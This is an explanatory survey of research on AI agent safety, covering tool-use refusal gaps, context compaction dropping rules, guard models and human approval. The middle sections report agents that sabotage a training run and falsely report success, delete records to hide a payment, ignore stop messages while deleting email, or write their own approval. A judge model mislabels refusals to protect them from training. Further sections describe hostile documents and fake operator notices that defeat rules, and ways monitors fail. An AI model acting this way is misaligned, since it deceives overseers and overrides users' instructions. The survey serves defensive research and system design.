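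Refusal rates fell in all eight models when they moved from chat to tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The models' internal activations still differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, so the drop wasn't simply a failure to detect harm. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful than in chat before the models refused it. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so an agent that reasons before acting may do better.

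Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether safety reminders close the gap. They wrote matching chat and tool versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval. The table shows what share of the requests the model refused in chat led to a forbidden action when it had tools.

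| Model | Neutral system prompt | Prompt with safety reminders | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The reminders helped every model, but Mistral-7B only slightly. Command R 7B had low rates mainly because it seldom used its tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions also named specific tools, so their wording may account for part of the gap.

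A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out. Nawal and colleagues tested page-fetching agents and found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A tester who read only the text would count these cases as safe.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, also found the gap in every frontier model it tested. Some newer models may have largely closed it for direct requests, as GPT-6-Luna did in Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, but not for attacks that adapt to the harness.

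### Agents that altered records or hid changes

Long tasks also give an agent chances to act against its operator, even when no attacker is involved. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour by placing models from six companies in simulated workplaces.

In one scenario, an agent helps run experiments at an AI company. The project lead has overruled its objection to a planned training run, which it thinks would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the agent, replaced a file that the training needed with one full of zeros. The training finished normally but had none of the intended effect, and the agent reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

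In another scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself 35,000 dollars and wants to hide it from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, then wrote a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment. When the founder called the payment record outdated, GPT-5.5 deleted the record. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. The harm came in stages, and several of the requests would look like ordinary office work on their own.

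In a third scenario, an agent at an AI company finds evidence that a published safety claim is misleading, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The table shows how many of each model's 20 runs ended in each kind of behaviour.

| Model | Secretly changed the training run | Openly changed or blocked it without permission | Altered records to hide the payment | Sent confidential information outside |
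|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

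Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined them against particular models, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in real workplaces, and the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test. The samples are also small, so a model with no violations in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The results do show that the behaviour depends on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the company's records, but it interfered with the training run more than half the time.

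The fourth study tested models that check other models' work. These judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and were asked to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use the label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it was wrong 16.7% of the time. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to give a label. Judges from other companies were wrong only 1.1% to 14.4% of the time, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

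A reviewer that is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, may therefore share the agent's motives as well as its mistakes. A separate guard or a human approver still needs a reliable record of what the agent did. The harness should log every tool call in a place the agent can't edit, and keep earlier versions of any file the agent changes. In the training scenario, such a log would have shown that the file was replaced, even if nobody asked about it.

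## What happens to safety rules when an agent's history is summarised?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue says she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Her screenshot shows that she sent four messages in about three minutes, asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop, while it kept looking for more old email to delete.

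The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. Her explanation doesn't cover why the agent carried on after her new messages, but later experiments show that compaction can make an agent break this kind of rule.

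### A summary written to continue the work

When the agent's history reaches a set number of tokens, the harness prompts a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise the work so far. It then discards the history and starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Many harnesses do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full. Some do it much earlier, because models get less accurate as their context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to summarise at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

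The summary is usually very short. In one set of tests, it replaced 100,000 tokens with an average of about 550. The model that writes it has to predict what the agent will need later, with no way to check the prediction. Chen, Pan and colleagues found that about 90% of the failures caused by compaction came from something the summary left out. Most of the others came from errors in the summary. For example, one summary turned an instruction to remove a function from one file into an instruction to remove it everywhere.

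A summary can easily leave out a standing prohibition. Anthropic's default prompt for compaction asks for whatever would help the model continue the task, such as its current state, next steps and lessons learned. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent can continue without the rules but needs them to continue correctly. The agent can recover much of what the summary omits by rereading its files, but a rule that a user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

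Suppose a pharmacy employee gives the refund agent 300 emails and tells it to prepare the refunds but pay none until she has checked the list. After 150 emails, the harness replaces the history with a summary. According to the summary, the agent is handling refund requests, has finished 150 and should continue with the rest. This is accurate but omits the instruction to wait, so an agent that reads only the summary has no reason to hold the payments.

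### Testing the same rule before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does ordinary work until the harness compacts the history, then gets a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last tool call for the forbidden action. Chen ran 1,323 sessions, 27 for each model in each condition, including some without the rule and some without compaction.

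| Model | Violations without the rule | Rule in full history | Rule in history, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Every model obeyed the rule in every run while the rule was in its context. After the history was summarised once, the average violation rate was 30%. DeepSeek and Kimi had higher violation rates than when they were given no rule at all, though with 27 runs per figure this could be chance.

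The violations depended on whether the rule was still in the summary. Chen had another model judge whether it was for five of the seven models, including runs in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it didn't. A smaller test gives more direct evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and 0% of the time when Chen put it back into the same summary.

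Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model couldn't have guessed. For five company rules, such as a 100-dollar limit on purchases or a ban on writing emails in other languages, it raised the violation rate by an average of 50 percentage points. For four norms that models mostly follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, it raised the rate by only 6 points. A developer who tests only whether the agent still refuses obviously harmful requests after compaction could easily miss the problem.

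The rule's location mattered even more. In tests of three models on the company rules, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's saved memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness kept. The pharmacy's system prompt is therefore safe from compaction if the harness keeps it word for word. The staff member's instruction to wait isn't safe, and neither is a refund policy the agent reads from a file during the session.

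### The model that writes the summary

GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main test, so it may be an unusually careful agent. Chen checked this by having one model write the summary and another continue from it. The table shows how often the agent broke a company rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
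| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule about half the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, while DeepSeek rarely broke it when it worked from GLM's. GLM's good result in the main test therefore came mostly from its summaries. The agent also matters, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the model writing the summary drives the failure and the agent doesn't.

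Each figure in this table comes from only 15 runs, so 7% is a single violation, and 53% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 79%. Chen also deliberately kept the summaries short. When he lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would ask for a 15-word summary of an agent's work, so the lower violation rates are probably closer to what an operator would see with histories as short as Chen's, which were only a few thousand tokens.

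### A hundred sessions with a large inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not delete any until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "Continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. No agent deleted email before compaction, but agents did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards.

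The researchers continued each of 20 summaries in five ways, producing 100 sessions. The rule survived in 25 of these sessions, and agents deleted email in 2 of them (8%). Agents deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). Because groups of five sessions share a summary, the results are less informative than results from 100 separate summaries would be.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, but agents still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. One agent wrote itself something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn. Losing the rule explains much of the damage, but an agent can also break a rule it has just read.

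The researchers then took more varied histories, most also about 100,000 tokens long, and inserted one of 15 rules into the first user message of each. On average, only 17% of the rules survived compaction, but the rate varied widely. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% of the rules in research tasks and 7% in chats. The researchers had built each long chat from more than 100 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first one was out of date.

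Rules were also much less likely to survive when the history was longer. On a set of agent tasks, about 90% of rules survived when the history had 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the best result from an open-weight model was 36%, even though the summaries were about the same length.

### Ten summaries in a row

A long task can need many summaries, each based on the one before. Salle and colleagues studied this with three models that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The task's first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original version. The prompt for the summaries asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

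If each summary lost a third of the remaining rules at random, the share left after ten would be:

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

That is less than 2% (or 2.6% with the exact figure for the first summary), but just over a third of the rules actually remained. So some rules are much more likely than others to last. A rule that is stated clearly in the first summary may be easy to copy into the next.

In this experiment, however, the number of rules lost depended mainly on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. In the runs that Salle and colleagues examined most closely, the three rules were lost about equally often, with each missing from 77% to 82% of the summaries. An operator therefore can't use the average across models to predict how one model will behave, and should test that model over as many summaries as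 a real task would need.

Daniel Vaughan's *The Compaction Cliff* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a University of Passau study. The first round of compaction removed nearly half of the safety rules, and 10% were left after five rounds. Later rounds removed a smaller share of the remaining rules on average, since halving the number five times would have left about 3%.

The type of rule matters more in real work. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions of people using a coding agent, and found 269 instructions that still applied when the harness summarised the history. The next summary dropped 19% of them, far less than in Wang's tests, probably because most were closely connected to the work in progress. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch. Most safety rules resemble the last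 two groups. These percentages depend partly on the model that judged the summaries, since a second model put the overall loss at 24.5%.

### Does a missing rule lead to a violation?

Every session in Chen's tests ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, but in ordinary work the issue may never come up. Salle and colleagues found that agents rebuilding programs broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary lacked it and 0.3% of cases where the summary included it. In the real coding sessions, where the rule came up again, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%).

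Both differences are in the same direction, but either could be due to chance. Some violations also had nothing to do with compaction. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, the cheating began before the first summary.

The risk therefore depends on how soon and how often the agent will have a chance to break the rule. The pharmacy's agent would have one with every remaining refund, as Yue's did with every remaining email. A rule about a rare event, such as a customer reporting an overdose, might be missing for weeks before anyone noticed.

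An operator also can't detect the loss by checking whether the agent still completes its tasks. For the two models in Salle's study that had very large context windows and compacted often enough to judge, the timing of compaction didn't measurably affect task scores. This suggests that operators could compact less often as a precaution without lowering task scores. Raising the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut GPT-5.4's average compactions per run from about 15 to 2. But each summary then has to cover more history, which made losses more likely in Wang's tests, and rules can lose their influence in a long context even without a summary.

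### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to preserve every rule from the user that should still apply. In the long chats, this raised the share of surviving rules from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, so most rules were still lost.

Pinning avoids the problem by storing the rules separately from the summary. The harness inserts them word for word after every compaction and checks that they are still there. In Chen's tests, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. They also didn't make the agents too cautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, agents with pinned rules completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents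 that had the rule in their full history.

*Ghost in the Context* (2026) finds that a more elaborate system for preserving rules has no measured advantage over repeating the exact rules and checking them before each action. A developer can therefore start with the simpler method.

Some applications in effect pin their rules by keeping them in a file that the harness reloads after each compaction. In *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, advises users to put lasting rules in such files because instructions typed in chat don't survive. Vaughan warns users of OpenAI's Codex that compaction can erode the rules in their files, so developers should check that their harness reloads the file.

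To pin rules, the harness must first identify which sentences are rules. This is easy for a company policy but harder for an instruction that a user types halfway through a task. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each new user message for instructions meant to last. The model adds any it finds to a list, which the harness places after every summary.

This extractor kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. In multiple-choice tests of what the agent should do next, the share of correct answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor did worst on rules about what the agent may do, which are often the most important for safety. It missed about 12% of them on average and 17% in long chats. The extractor looks for rules only in the user's messages, so a hostile email can't add one to the list. For the same reason, the extractor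 misses rules in policy documents.

Slipstream checks each summary before the agent uses it. While one model writes the summary, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did and corrects the summary if it lacks anything the agent relied on. This raised accuracy on coding and research tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points. This check is less suitable for preserving a prohibition, because a few steps of ordinary work may not involve it.

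### Where pinning fails

A pinned rule is still only an advisory safeguard. When Chen placed a fake operator notice in the recent part of the conversation, saying that a new policy replaced the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement to the pinned rules that nothing in the conversation could override them reduced the rate only to 10%. The model receives both the rule and the notice as text and can't reliably distinguish which one comes from the operator. Chen's solution is for operators to change rules through a separate channel that no text in the conversation can imitate.

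Attackers can also target the summary by putting text in a document that leads the model to leave out a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted one fixed version of this attack, but the most effective of several versions led to violations in 65% of runs. Marking documents as untrusted did not help, because the mark can't restore a rule that the summary left out. Pinning worked against the fixed attacks, because the harness restores the rule whatever the summary contains.

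Rules also expire. Once the staff member has checked the refunds, the instruction to wait no longer applies, and an agent that still sees it may refuse to finish the job. The harness therefore needs a way to remove a pinned rule, but the agent should not decide when to remove it, since one of Wang's agents wrote its own approval and then deleted email.

Pinning the real rules doesn't stop a summary from adding false ones. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of summaries contained permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. In one case, an agent turned a single rejected action into a general requirement to ask for approval. In an early set of tests mostly involving such invented requirements, the agent asked for confirmation in 98% of runs, which fell to 59% when the false sentences were replaced with neutral text. Invented permissions are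 more serious because they could let the agent pay the refunds, whereas invented requirements mostly waste time.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's memory

Compaction can't remove the pharmacy's 50-euro limit from the refund tool, because the limit was never in the agent's history. The harness can enforce the instruction to wait in a similar way, by withholding the payment tool until the staff member presses a button outside the chat. If the summary then leaves out her instruction, the agent may try to pay, but it can't. In Wang's inbox experiment, by contrast, the delete tool worked whether or not anyone had approved the deletion.

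The developer has to make sure that enforcement doesn't depend on the summary. Some systems work out what an agent may do from the user's latest message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, put the summary where a user's message would normally go. Software that looks for the latest user message after the history is summarised therefore finds text that a model wrote, which may repeat something from a hostile document.

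In one of the paper's tests, the resulting permissions included an account that appeared in the summary but neither of the user's own messages would have authorised. When the most advanced models wrote the summaries, they marked the hostile instruction as hostile, and the software then left the account out. It is safer for the harness to store the user's original messages separately and calculate permissions only from those.

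Enforcement also can't cover every rule. *Ghost in the Context* notes that its monitor blocks only violations that a developer can express in the monitor's policy language. The pharmacy can easily write a check for "pay nothing before approval", but not for "be especially careful with customers who seem confused". For rules like the second, the harness can only pin them and test whether the agent still follows them after several summaries.

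## Who should check an action before it runs?

Code can't check a rule like "be especially careful with customers who seem confused", so something else has to judge whether an action follows it. The agent is a poor judge of its own actions, because models often miss their own mistakes and a hostile email may have misled it. The pharmacy can instead use fixed rules for what code can decide, and have a guard model or a person check the rest.

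### One refund, three checkers

Suppose a staff member tells the agent to refund the damaged ibuprofen in a customer's order. The ibuprofen cost 8.90 euros, but the agent mistakenly proposes refunding the whole 42-euro order to the customer's card.

| Checker | What it receives | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule in the refund tool | Order number, amount and card | Allow, because 42 euros is below the 50-euro cap and the money goes to the original card |
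| Guard model | The staff member's request, the agent's tool calls and the refund policy | Block, because the request covers one item and the call refunds all of them |
| Person with a short prompt | "Refund 42 euros to the original card?" | Approve, because nothing looks wrong |
| Person with the full case | The request, the order and the proposed refund | Correct the amount, or approve it if she knows the whole parcel was damaged |

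The fixed rule is fast and consistent and uses little compute, but it doesn't take the staff member's request into account. The guard can compare the action with that request. The person may know something that isn't in any record, such as what the customer said on the phone, but she is the slowest checker and depends on what is on her screen.

Code should therefore make every decision it can make reliably. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle in a system for applications with one or more agents. Code checks message formats and which agents may contact each other, while models judge the content of messages and whether the user's request supports an action. Across six sets of tests, the system cut the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent's model.

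### Guards that look up the policy

A guard model needs the pharmacy's rules to check an action. A developer can train it to apply them, using labelled examples, but every change to the refund policy then requires new examples and more training. Alternatively, the harness can find the relevant part of the written policy and put it in the guard's context with the proposed action, much as it gives the assistant leaflets. If the pharmacy changes its policy on damaged goods, it edits one paragraph and the guard receives the new rule with the next proposed refund.

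*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) briefly describes several guards that work from explicit rules. GuardAgent turns a user's policies into checks that software can run. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and applies them using probabilistic reasoning. AGrail adapts its rules during use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model, takes the developer's written policy as part of its input.

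A developer can read and test a check written as code before anyone relies on it. Rules that adapt save work, but someone should review the changes, because one mistaken verdict could otherwise become a lasting rule.

The harness can also retrieve past cases, such as refunds that staff approved or rejected. These may help with rules that are hard to put into words, like the one about confused customers. But an earlier approval doesn't authorise a new action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for the company's coding agent that sometimes let a dangerous action through because the user had approved a similar one before.

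An operator can also change that guard's rules without retraining. Its prompt has a fixed part on how to interpret actions and three parts that users can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. Retrieval adds a risk because a search may find the general rule but miss the exception, so if the refund policy fits on two pages, the harness should send all of it.

### Judging the text or the effect

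Many guard models were originally trained to recognise harmful text in chats. But an agent's most damaging action may contain no harmful text. For example, a call that deletes a customer's record looks much like one that deletes a duplicate.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares text moderators with guards trained to judge an agent's actions. The table shows F1 scores for judging single actions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe actions the guard catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

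| Guard | Trained to judge | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| ProGuard | Text | 9.6 | 82.4 |
| TS-Guard | Actions | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard | Actions | 93.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 90.3 | 76.4 |

Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in TS-Bench-Dojo, yet about 71% of its verdicts were correct because most of the actions were safe. The text moderators did slightly better than StepGuard on TS-Bench-Harm, probably because harmful requests there are easier to recognise from their wording. An operator who expects the dangers tested in both benchmarks may want to use a text moderator alongside a guard like StepGuard.

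StepGuard is a small model that checks a proposed action, given the user's request, the available tools and the history. To train it, Zheng and colleagues generated sets of agent runs that are identical up to a decisive step. In one version the agent takes an unsafe action, in another it declines, and in a third it finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless task uses the same tools, so the guard can't just learn, for example, that sending email is dangerous.

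After its first stage of training, StepGuard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage gave more weight to whichever kind StepGuard was getting wrong more often, which lowered its accuracy on unsafe cases to 86.4% and raised it on safe ones to 78.4%.

The researchers then used StepGuard to check a working agent. It cut the average success rate of attacks in two sets of tests by 77.3%, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of these tests used attackers that adapt to the guard.

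*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tries to work out what a command would do before judging it. Someone can disguise a delete command so that a simple word search won't find it. AgentTrust first rewrites such commands in a plain form, then applies 170 rules about effects such as deleting files or exposing passwords. A language model can judge the unclear cases. AgentTrust also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding its contents and sending them to a website.

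The checker can allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. It can also suggest a safer command. If the language model is unavailable, the action goes to review instead of running.

AgentTrust gave the correct verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang wrote, and in 96.7% of another 630. Yang had revised the rules before the second result, so that result doesn't show how well the rules handle unfamiliar commands.

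### Nine catches and twenty false alarms

A high accuracy figure can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the pharmacy's agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A guard that misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones will catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It will also flag about 20 of the 990 legitimate ones, so only 9 of its roughly 29 alarms are correct.

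If h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of legitimate actions that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = hc / [hc + (1 − h)f]

In this example the result is about 31%. With the same guard, it would be about 4% if only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful.

Anthropic's guard for Claude Code handles this problem in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides. The table applies Anthropic's published error rates to the pharmacy's 1,000 actions.

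| Guard | Harmful actions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9.0 | 20 | 31% |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 84 | 10% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 8.3 | 4 | 68% |

The second stage removes about 80 false alarms but lets through one more harmful action. That is a good trade for a 5-euro refund but not for an action that deletes the customer database. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

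How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on what the harness does next. Claude Code sends the agent the guard's reason for blocking the action, and the agent usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go to the user. The pharmacy could send the 29 flagged actions to a staff member, who would then check 29 actions instead of 1,000. Nearly a third of them would be harmful, so she would also have more reason to check each one carefully.

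### Guards that predict consequences

Some actions cause harm only several steps later. A predictive guard uses a model to forecast what an action would lead to, then judges the forecast. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach on digital office work and simulated household tasks. They compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent acts without any forecast.
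- With optional prediction, the agent can request a forecast and decide what to do with it.
- With enforced prediction, software checks each eligible action and blocks it if the forecast is too risky. The agent then proposes a different action, which goes through the same check.

The table shows the results for digital tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: enforced |
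|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced prediction made all four models safer on these tasks, but GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Enforced prediction also used an average of 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction. Optional prediction made two of the models less safe. Agents that requested a forecast usually changed their next action, but this rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

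The household results were more mixed. Enforced prediction raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Enforced prediction also used about three times as many tokens.

One reason is that the forecasts were unreliable. Models could score well on overall accuracy while missing many risky actions, because most actions were safe. They also tended to miss more risks when forecasting further ahead, where forecasts should be most useful.

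Even a correct warning may not prevent harm. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation had no way to do that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water with the strip still on.

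Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the forecasts to see whether their content mattered. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a safety gain doesn't show that the agent used the forecast properly.

The test's design explains much of this result. Four of the five kinds of corruption changed the explanation but kept the guard's judgement of whether the action was risky. The software could therefore still block risky actions, but the agent got no useful advice on what to do instead. These corruptions didn't always help, and three of them made Gemini both less safe and less useful.

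The fifth kind reversed the guard's judgement, so it blocked actions it considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most actions are safe, so a reversed guard blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Developers can use a reversed guard as a control in their tests. If it scores as well on safety as the real guard, an agent can probably get a high safety score by doing very little.

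Prediction is hard for the pharmacy to justify for small refunds that fixed rules already limit, but it may be worthwhile for rare actions that are difficult to undo, such as merging two customers' records.

### People who approve almost everything

An alternative is to ask a person before every action. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, though possibly for reasons other than safety.

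In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

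Approval prompts can also fail because they don't explain what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves running a script, for example, allows everything in it, even if the prompt doesn't show its contents.

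Letting people write rules in advance might reduce the number of approval prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review, and the third group set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

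The group that set its own rules had the weakest protection. Its block rate for excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

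Yan's results also suggest that people can be useful reviewers when a session is short. Yan's participants who approved each action did at least as well as automatic review, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than Anthropic's guard. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as payments. Many of Anthropic's testers saw dozens, about computer commands. The pharmacy's staff are in a similar position to Yan's participants if they get only a few questions a day from the harness.

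### Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting a guard model replace most of the approval prompts. In August 2026, it announced that this automatic mode would become the default for several types of Claude Code account. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. The guard checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, unless a narrow rule already allows them.

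The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the guard that a dangerous command is safe, and instructions on a hostile web page can't reach the guard through tool results. But the guard may lack useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the guard can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

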